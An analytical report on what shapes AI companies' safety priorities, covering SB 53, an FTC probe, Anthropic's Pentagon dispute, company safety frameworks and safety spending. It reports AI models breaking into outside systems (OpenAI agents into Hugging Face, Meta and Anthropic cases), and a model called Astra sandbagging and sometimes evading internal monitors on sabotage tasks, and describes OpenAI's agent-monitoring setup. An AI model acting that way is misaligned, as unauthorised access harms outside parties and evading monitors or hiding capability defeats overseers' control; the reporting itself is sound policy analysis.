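This vagueness may have made it easier to sign, because President Trump and Amodei could agree on auditors and board committees without agreeing on which risks the auditors should look for. Two days earlier, ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) had reported that Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China.

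### The Federal Trade Commission

American consumer protection law pushes companies to work on everyday harms. In October 2026, CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces that law, had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation it began that summer. The FTC reportedly asked about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and change how it designs its models.

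The FTC is relying on its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which generally requires it to show that a company misled or hurt its customers. It could easily make that case for a user whose private conversations leaked or a teenager whom a chatbot harmed. Wrongful-death lawsuits by users' families also push companies to address these kinds of harm. A consumer case about a possible future pandemic would be much harder to bring.

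The investigation could still affect work on catastrophic risks. If a company tells customers that it tests every model for dangerous abilities and then skips a test, the statement could count as deceptive. As with SB 53, a company can lower its legal risk either by keeping such promises or by making fewer of them.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Customers can punish a company for its stated limits, and the best-documented example is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited two uses of Claude, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a court opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.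 On February 24 he gave Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, three days to accept this, and Anthropic refused on February 26.

President Trump responded quickly, directing federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later a Pentagon official ordered Claude removed within 180 days. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists agreements in May with eight AI companies for classified networks. A limit that only one supplier keeps may therefore do little to restrain a customer that has other suppliers.

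Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. The Pentagon worried that Anthropic might interfere with its own product during a military operation. It cited incidents including one in which an Anthropic executive questioned how a contractor had used Claude in an operation abroad. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding and denied having a remote "kill switch".

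Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, so two courts heard the case, and they disagreed. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views, and wrote that it wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic". On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the definition of a supply chain risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

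Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), and she warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases.

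The courts' disagreement affects how to read companies' warnings. If Lin is right, criticising the government's plans for AI was enough to bring punishment, and other companies have a reason to keep quiet about military risks. If the appeals court is right, a company can warn about AI freely and risks punishment only when it refuses something a customer wants. On either view, Anthropic's refusal is much better evidence of its priorities than a speech would be.

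The financial cost of the refusal is uncertain. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but a company suing over its losses has a reason to give a high figure. When the appeals court declined to suspend the designation in April, it referred to a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that the political backlash could outlast the case. Nolan reports that the company expects it might suffer "significant reputational harm" whoever wins, and that customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. Those customers could include businesses with no interest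 in weapons.

The prohibitions that caused this were in Anthropic's contract terms. Safety frameworks mostly don't cover military use, and a drone that chooses its own targets doesn't fit any of the risk categories they most commonly track. SB 53 also excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. Comparing companies only by their frameworks would therefore miss what was probably Anthropic's most expensive safety commitment of the year. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained in September that companies were talking about existential risk again even though militaries already use AI systems to kill people.

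### What changed after the Hugging Face break-in

An accident can change a company's priorities faster than a law, because it shows that a particular danger is real and that the company's precautions failed. In the case of OpenAI and Hugging Face, the main events took about two months:

- **June 27:** OpenAI's staff got the monitoring alert about the agents and let the evaluation continue.
- **July:** OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. After the incident it stopped running its strongest models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored this work piece by piece under tighter controls.
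- **August 7:** In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It began to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools.
- **August 18:** OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold. It also promised to revise its Preparedness Framework, which is the name of its safety framework.
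- **Later in August:** OpenAI backed SB 53 and asked for the law to go further and require monitoring of models during development.
- **September 1:** OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the "Critical" threshold, the first model to do so. With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

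One of the new rules directly addresses what went wrong on June 27. If an automated monitor finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

It is less clear how much monitoring OpenAI had in June. In Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped, because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. This seems to conflict with the June 27 alert, unless the alert came from a different system, such as an ordinary network security tool. OpenAI admitted in its August post that it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which a model used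 tools. If Pachocki is right, OpenAI was paying for monitoring before the accident but used much of it in the wrong place.

OpenAI attributes the changes to both the break-in at Hugging Face and the discovery about Astra. Astra's "Critical" rating would have triggered some safeguards during development even without the break-in. The first pause is the easiest to attribute to the break-in because it came straight afterwards. The extra monitoring of Astra, which started on August 7, came from the test results. The two causes arrived so close together that nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed to the longer training pause or the plan to rewrite the framework.

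Other companies had similar accidents at about the same time, which allows a rough comparison. In early August Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system after a testing company misconfigured its internet access, according to Rep. Lieu's office's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Anthropic disclosed its four cases of unauthorised access in September. OpenAI paused training, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, and Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown. These responses fit fairly well with what the three companies' leaders had said about risk, which suggests that stated priorities affect how a company reacts to an accident. But the accidents were not equally serious, Meta could put some of the blame on its contractor, and only OpenAI was dealing with a model like Astra that summer.

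### Whether the priority or the pressure came first

The order of events is a rough guide to what caused a company's priorities. If a company stated a priority before anyone pressed for it, outside pressure probably wasn't the cause.

Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks for catastrophic risk before California passed SB 53, and Constantin dates most of OpenAI's to December 2023. California's legislators acknowledged in the law that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice. At that stage, companies influenced the law at least as much as it influenced them. Since January 2026, the law has prevented large developers from simply deleting a framework they no longer want.

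Anthropic's limits on military use also came before the pressure. They were already in its terms when Hegseth issued his order in January, and the company kept them after it knew the consequences of refusing. This is stronger evidence than the early frameworks, which required companies to give up relatively little at the time. It is not conclusive, though, because Anthropic had already loosened its terms once to win national security work, so it was willing to compromise up to a point. By late February the dispute was also so public that Anthropic might have lost the trust of staff and other customers if it had given in.

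OpenAI's record is mixed. It was testing models for hacking ability and had a "Critical" threshold long before the break-in, but it widened its monitoring and introduced the 30-minute rule afterwards. It also came out in support of SB 53 after the break-in, when the law had been in force for nearly eight months and endorsing it required little of the company. Its request for compulsory monitoring during development was more significant, though OpenAI had just started doing this itself and a legal duty would have raised its competitors' costs too.

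OpenAI and Anthropic publicly asked for independent testing or audits in September, before they signed the White House accord, so it committed them to something they already said they wanted. Zuckerberg spent the same month arguing that each company should look after its own safety, but Meta then joined five other companies in signing the accord. Political pressure seems a likelier explanation than a change of mind. The accord didn't require him to give up much, however, because it contains no slowdown and each company hires its own auditor.

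For everyday harms, the FTC has made it harder to tell whether a company is acting from conviction. If OpenAI or Anthropic announces better protection for users in 2027, conviction may well be a reason, but the announcement will also have followed a subpoena.

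## How a risk gets into a company's safety framework

The law now requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, but it lets them test for more risks than the legal minimum and decide how much danger is too much. OpenAI explains its choices in unusual detail. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria a risk must meet to become a tracked category.

As of early December 2026, the April 15, 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework still seems to be the current one. OpenAI promised in August 2026 to "evolve" the framework but gave no date or new wording. When it rated its Astra model "Critical" for hacking on September 1, it still used the 2025 definition of that threshold.

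### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI tracks an AI capability if the risk it creates is all of these:

- Plausible: somebody can describe a chain of causes that leads from advanced AI to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or borrow tests whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
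- Net new: people could not already cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with that little skill using the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

Biological weapons fit these tests best. It is easy to describe how a novice might use a chatbot to make a known pathogen. Experts can write test questions for each stage of the work, which OpenAI divides into five, from the first idea to the release. A search engine in 2021 would not have given a novice the same help. An epidemic could kill thousands of people, and the deaths would be irreversible.

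Cybersecurity and AI self-improvement are the other two tracked categories. Below them OpenAI has five "research categories", which it studies without setting fixed thresholds:

- long-range autonomy, or carrying out a long plan without human direction;
- sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly in a test;
- autonomous replication and adaptation, which includes copying itself and resisting shutdown;
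- undermining safeguards;
- nuclear and radiological weapons.

Measurability differs from the other four tests because it depends on the state of the science as well as on the danger. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear weapons down to a research category, partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and so the company can't study the risk fully. It also pointed out that a bomb maker needs fissile material, which a chatbot can't supply. That need makes the harm less likely, while the secrecy would make the risk hard to test for however likely the harm was.

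OpenAI seems to have applied the tests more generously to self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold there if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. That help is not itself a harm, and it could lead to thousands of deaths only through several uncertain steps. OpenAI worries that AI research could speed up until new dangers appear faster than people can detect and control them. The worry is reasonable, but accepting it means that a risk can pass the tests on an indirect and partly speculative argument if the company takes the argument seriously.

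Most everyday harms don't meet OpenAI's criteria for inclusion in its safety framework. Fraud and discrimination existed long before 2021 and mostly do their damage gradually, as worsened mental distress often does. OpenAI says its other safety work covers many harms below the framework's severity threshold, and that it set that threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. But under the framework, test results can block a release only if they concern a risk it covers.

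OpenAI acknowledges in one footnote that Meta's framework partly informed the tests, and in another that its own reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Some of the similarity between companies' lists could therefore come from copying rather than from a leader's conviction or outside pressure.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI used to treat persuasion as a risk to track alongside cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, and autonomy. It named these risks in its plans for the British AI safety summit in 2023. For GPT-4o's system card in August 2024, it compared how much AI-written and human-written material changed people's political opinions. The AI material was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons but not overall. OpenAI rated the model "medium" for persuasion and "low" in every other category.

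In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion as a category. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and mentioned its support for standards and state laws on showing where online content comes from. OpenAI wrote only that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", without naming which of the five tests persuasion fails.

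It is hard to tell which one OpenAI had in mind:

- Persuasion is a plausible cause of severe harm, for instance if propaganda sets off mass violence, but the harm depends on what a great many people then decide to do.
- OpenAI had measured it for GPT-4o, though a shift in opinion during an experiment may be a poor guide to an election.
- Severity is probably the biggest obstacle, because OpenAI counts only deaths, injuries and money. A stolen election might involve none of these on the required scale and still be a disaster.
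- Propaganda is old. A machine that holds millions of cheap personal conversations is arguably new, and the "net new" test does allow for changes in scale and cost.
- Opinions usually change slowly and can change back, whereas an election result is much harder to undo.

None of these is a clear failure except perhaps severity, and that depends on OpenAI's choice to count harm in lives and dollars.

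Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions to the change for Fortune in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights faked political media, thought it was a mistake because language models are getting more persuasive, and he wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, who studies technology policy, objected that persuasion can be extremely dangerous to particular people, such as children or people under authoritarian governments. A safety researcher with no ties to OpenAI defended the decision. He thought usage rules were a reasonable way to handle disinformation, which is vaguer than a weapons attack and harder to test for before release.

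The defence is right that testing is difficult, because a company can't easily simulate an influence campaign. It can also watch for real ones once people are using the model. But usage rules apply to customers, so they don't restrict OpenAI the way a tracked category does. If a future model turned out to be far more persuasive than any human, OpenAI could ban campaigns from using it and still release it on schedule.

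Persuasion returned to OpenAI's listed risks a year later. In May 2026 the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. It covers the four risks that the Code makes compulsory, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI set three tiers of danger for cyberattacks, for biological and chemical weapons, and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. It called its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and repeated that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. So although the law led OpenAI to list manipulation, it apparently didn't change the company's view of what is worth testing.

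Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. Google and OpenAI had both signed the EU Code that summer, which could explain why Google acted when it did. But Google put manipulation in its main framework with a threshold, while OpenAI put it in a compliance document without one. Both faced the same legal pressure, so the Code can't explain this difference, which probably reflects what each company believed about the risk or about the value of testing for it.

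### What five companies track

The table compares the frameworks as they stood at the end of 2025. Several have changed since, including Anthropic's.

| Risk | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Watched, no threshold | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked |
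| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked | No | No |
| Manipulation | Removed in April 2025 | No | Tracked | No | No |
| Loss of control | Research categories | Only through its AI research threshold | Exploratory | No | Tracked |
| Fraud, discrimination, loss of privacy | No | No | No | No | No |

All five companies agreed about biological and chemical weapons, and none tracked the everyday harms in the last row. They disagreed most about manipulation and loss of control, where the evidence is thinner and companies have to rely more on judgement.

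These lists only loosely match what the companies' leaders say. Meta's is the shortest, which fits Mark Zuckerberg's view that customers and liability will deal with misaligned AI. But Anthropic, whose leaders talk about loss of control more than almost anyone, had no separate threshold for it. xAI had one, but it was very easy to meet, because the company would accept a model that was dishonest in fewer than half of cases on a standard honesty benchmark. A tick in a table like this therefore doesn't show how strict a company's threshold is.

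### How researchers have scored the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) rates twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill people. The criteria cover how a company identifies and analyses risks, what it does about them, and who is responsible. Overall scores were low, between 8% and 35%.

For coverage of known risks, OpenAI scored 63% and Google DeepMind 43%, even though Google DeepMind tracks manipulation and OpenAI doesn't. OpenAI's research categories and published tests may have raised its score, because the researchers also wanted companies to justify leaving risks out. They found that companies mostly do this poorly. OpenAI's treatment of persuasion is better than not mentioning the risk, since readers can see that OpenAI considered it and can dispute the company's tests. But readers can't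 check the decision to leave persuasion out without knowing which test it failed.

A percentage like this depends on how the researchers weight their criteria. A company could also raise its score by writing a good explanation for leaving out a risk it should include.

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues examined OpenAI's framework alone in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (2025). They compared it with the 24 risks on the MIT list, which Saeri helped compile, and sorted its wording by how strongly it pushes the company to act or not act. A company can "demand" a step of itself, for example, or merely "request", "encourage" or "allow" it. They found that OpenAI requests evaluation of only a small minority of the 24 risks, encourages the release of models with "medium" capabilities for severe harm, and allows its chief executive to release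 more dangerous ones.

The finding about "medium" models is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI dropped that label in 2025, so the finding now applies to models below the "High" threshold, and every framework lets a company release models that fall below some threshold. This doesn't settle whether OpenAI set its threshold in the right place. The finding about the chief executive is more serious because it applies to every category in the framework.

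### What happens once a risk is tracked

For each tracked category, OpenAI describes how the harm could happen and sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds. It then runs automated tests on every new model that could plausibly reach a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, which can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask experts for a deeper study. If the model has crossed it, staff write a report on the safeguards, and the group recommends whether to release the model. OpenAI also promises to publish its test results for each tracked category with each major release.

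OpenAI requires stronger security for models that reach "High" in any of the three categories. For biological and cyber capabilities, it also requires protection against malicious users before the model's release. It requires protection against the model itself only for cyber capabilities, in case the model acts against OpenAI's intentions during large-scale use by employees. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical blog post, warns that setting the cyber threshold too high would also delay the safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI does list a report on misalignment for models that are "High" in any category, but only as a "potential response" under one of its research categories.

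The rule is much stricter at the "Critical" level, where OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a "Critical" standard. The same blog post criticized OpenAI for not yet having worked out those safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model was "Critical", so it paused all work on the model that did not meet new security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework. OpenAI disclosed on August 18 that some training and testing had continued. The company could argue that it had specified its safeguards on the day it announced the problem, so work that met them could go on. A stricter reader would expect all work to stop until OpenAI had published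 a "Critical" standard in the framework itself, which it doesn't seem to have done. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28 and released the model on September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning.

Even so, the framework probably made a difference. OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold, and it initially limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The safeguards also improved. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The framework's effect would be hard to separate from the shock of the Hugging Face break-in, but it gave staff who wanted to slow down a written rule to cite.

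Other results mattered less to the release because they belonged to research categories, which cover dangers that OpenAI studies without fixed thresholds. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when testers told it to, which is called sandbagging. It could also sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks, which falls under undermining safeguards. OpenAI released Astra anyway because the model did these things mostly on instruction and broke fewer safety restrictions overall than its predecessor. That may well be a good reason, but with no threshold for either ability, OpenAI had not committed in advance to any result that would have stopped the release.

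OpenAI later held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Companies can hold back a model without a framework, and it isn't clear that the framework was the reason in this case.

### How companies can loosen their own rules

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a model with "High" or "Critical" abilities but without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly admit the change and stay more protective than the competitor.

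The argument for this clause is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if anybody can get the same dangerous help from another. But the last condition is weaker than it looks. If a careless company releases a model with almost no protection, OpenAI could reduce its own safeguards to just above that level, and a third company with a similar clause could then lower its own in response. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether the overall risk had increased, while it was losing customers to the competitor.

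Other companies' frameworks also let them relax their commitments depending on what competitors did. From 2024, Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind wrote that whether it followed its own framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar rules. Meta reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a Meta model could drop out of that level if a competitor released an equally dangerous one.

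OpenAI's leaders can also overrule their own experts. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone he chooses, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. OpenAI states that its leaders can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The leaders also appoint the group's members to one-year terms. The main check inside the company is the board, which can reverse decisions and has a committee that can review them. Sam Altman's views on which risks are acceptable therefore matter much more than an ordinary public statement, because he can apply them to each release.

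The split between OpenAI's two frameworks may weaken the rules further. SB 53, the California law, requires a company to comply with the framework it publishes under that law, and OpenAI names its *Frontier Governance Framework* as that document. That framework omits the older Preparedness Framework's order to halt development at "Critical". OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach, but breaking the halt rule might not violate SB 53 unless a court found that OpenAI had misled the public about the rule. Leaving the rule out is a sensible way to limit legal risk, but it probably makes OpenAI's strictest promise one of the hardest to enforce.

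In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. Version 3.0, from February 2026, no longer contained that commitment in its original form. Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and put much of the stricter material in the second group. It would still consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In exchange, it promised regular public reports on risk and a published list of safety goals.

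Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training while its competitors raced ahead. If only the careful companies stop, the careless ones will have the most capable models. A promise that a company doesn't expect to keep is also worth little, and withdrawing it openly is more honest. But the promise to pause was valuable because it didn't depend on what other companies did. A company that will stop only when it is ahead can always find a competitor close enough to justify continuing, and Anthropic itself decides whether it is ahead.

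Version 3.0, which loosened Anthropic's rule on pausing, came out on February 24, the day of Pete Hegseth's ultimatum over military use. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms that same week, so it is hard to attribute the looser rule to a general loss of nerve. One difference is that Anthropic could keep the military limits on its own, but had come to think that pausing alone was pointless. Dario Amodei's call in September for the whole industry to slow down fits this view.

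## Money, staff and computing power spent on safety

A safety framework commits a company to testing its models and adding safeguards, but not to spending any particular amount on this work. No large AI developer appears to publish a safety budget. People quote various percentages instead, but these measure different things, and some are unrelated to budgets.

### What the published accounts show

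Anthropic had to disclose its finances to investors in the prospectus it filed in October 2026. American rules require a company to report its research and development costs but not to split them by purpose, so alignment research can be reported on the same line as the training of the next model. Mowshowitz's ten main takeaways from the filing include $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power, but no amount for safety. He also thinks Anthropic is playing down its willingness to pay real costs for safety. That would make sense in a document for shareholders, who may see such spending as money lost, while the public would probably like the figure to be large.

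Outside estimates don't show how much AI companies spend on safety either. *Leading AI companies*, a dataset from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. When Epoch AI breaks down AI companies' spending, it uses four categories: computing for research, other computing, staff, and everything else. For Anthropic, it relies on press reports of the company's projections and can't separate even the staff costs.

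The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit attached to OpenAI, has committed $25 billion to curing disease and "AI resilience", according to OpenAI's answers to a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). In March 2026, the foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion of this within a year. OpenAI didn't say how much would go to each area. AI resilience is a broad label that covers independent testing and basic safety research but also industry standards, where OpenAI's example was a new institute for young people's safety. None of this money is part of the company's own research budget.

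*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in Science by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, put safety's share of AI publications, including those from universities, at 1 to 3%. In the same article, they urged companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, so a reader can easily mistake the first figure for a share of spending too. The article is one likely origin of the common claim that AI companies spend a few percent of their budgets on safety.

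### Anthropic's 6%

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies report how much of their AI research AI does, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide up their computing power. Anthropic also gave its own numbers, including the most direct figure on safety spending. Safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between July 13 and July 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

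The 6% figure excludes salaries and the computing power used to answer customers' requests, so it isn't safety's share of Anthropic's budget. Anthropic also pointed out that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Designing a test for deception, for example, may take months of thought but relatively few chips. Safety's share of Anthropic's researchers could therefore be well above 6%.

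The figure gives a rough upper limit on safety spending in dollars. If that week was typical and Anthropic used all its chips for research, 6% of nearly $10 billion would be about $600 million a quarter. The real amount must be lower, because Anthropic also uses chips to serve its customers. If research took half the computing power, which is a guess, safety would get about $300 million a quarter, more than two-thirds of what the company spent on all its computing in 2023. When a budget grows this fast, safety spending can rise steeply even while its share falls.

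It is much harder to tell whether Anthropic's spending follows its stated priorities. The 6% covers all safety work, so it doesn't show whether loss of control gets more than weapons misuse. It also covers only one week, and no other company has published a figure measured the same way. Anthropic said it would expect its numbers to shift if companies coordinated to slow AI development. It therefore expects its allocation to depend partly on what its competitors do, as its support for a slowdown does.

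### How the definition changes the share

The share of spending that goes to safety, like the number of safety staff, depends on which work counts as safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define the work that makes AI more capable, so that outsiders could limit it. They think the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect definition and expect companies to relabel activities if it helps them, so they propose counting doubtful cases as capabilities work. A company that reports its own safety spending has an incentive to count those cases as safety work.

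The company in this table is invented, and so are all its figures.

| Yearly spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Improving its models | $5,000 million |
| Serving customers | $4,000 million |
| Filtering customers' requests | $300 million |
| Monitoring its own AI agents | $250 million |
| Protecting model weights from thieves | $200 million |
| Alignment research | $100 million |
| Content moderation and user protection | $100 million |
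| Dangerous-capability tests | $50 million |
| **Total** | **$10,000 million** |

Under a narrow definition, only alignment research and dangerous-capability tests count as safety. They cost $150 million, which is 1.5% of all spending, or 2.9% of research spending if research means those two items plus the work on improving models. Under a broad definition, everything except the two largest items counts, and safety's share of all spending is 10%. If the company also counted training on human ratings, which might be a tenth of its work on improving models, the share would rise to 15%.

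A company could mistakenly report 19% by dividing the broad safety total by research spending alone, although most of that total didn't go to research.

Independent checks would help, provided that everyone used the same categories. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how much computing power goes to AI research, to safety research and to customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. In Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a sample report lists the filters that protect a product separately from research that doesn't improve capabilities, and gives 4% to each. With separate lines, readers could add up whichever items they consider safety. (The two 4% figures illustrate the format and don't come from any company, so they shouldn't join the estimates in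 circulation.)

### OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI said it was dedicating 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the effort over those four years. No law required this promise, so it is a good test of whether a company that says it fears losing control of AI will commit resources to preventing it.

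The promise was vague about how much computing power the team would get. "Over four years" could mean a fifth of the chips throughout, or a total that averaged 5% a year. "Secured to date" also fixed the amount at its 2023 level while OpenAI kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing triples every year. If its computing power grew at the same rate, OpenAI could have kept its promise by giving the team a fifth of the 2023 amount, which would be about 7% of its total in 2024 and about 2% in 2025.

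OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and said it would spread the work across its other research groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received close to the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

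In August 2024 Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". OpenAI told a group of US senators that it had always meant the promise to cover the whole company. This is a bit hard to accept because the original announcement introduced the new team and the 20% in the same sentence. The company-wide promise is also much easier to keep, since OpenAI could count product filters and monitoring as well as research. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published figures showing whether it kept either version.

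Leike had just left after a disagreement, and Fortune's sources were anonymous, so their accounts could be one-sided. But the accounts agree with each other, and OpenAI could have answered them by publishing how much computing power the team received. The promise had some effect: the team published research, and OpenAI helped fund $10 million in grants to outside researchers. Still, this is probably the clearest case of a company not giving a stated priority the resources it had promised. The team was also working toward a distant goal while competing for chips with products that OpenAI could sell immediately.

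### What OpenAI's 20% for monitoring measures

OpenAI published a different 20% figure in August 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company began monitoring many more of its models during training and testing. It said in its announcement that this monitoring uses computing power equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", and that the share varies a lot between types of work.

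Training by reward involves a lot of inference (running a model to produce output, rather than adjusting its weights), because the model has to attempt each task before it can get a reward. OpenAI's new system checks the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word). It passes anything that looks suspicious to automated investigators, which use far more computing power to examine the model's reasoning and everything it did with its tools. The investigators look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards, so most of the money spent on this monitoring goes towards preventing loss of control.

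The 20% applies only to the work under monitoring. To use invented numbers again, suppose OpenAI had 100 chips and 30 of them were running models that it monitored. The monitors would need about six more of the 100, or 6% of the company's computing power. If only ten chips were running monitored models, the share would be 2%. The real share is unknown because OpenAI did not say how much of its computing it monitors, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out. Even if OpenAI monitored everything, monitoring would take one-sixth of the total, since every 100 chips of other work would need 20 more for monitoring. Constantin therefore overstated the cost in calling it "a fifth of the machine, spent watching the machine".

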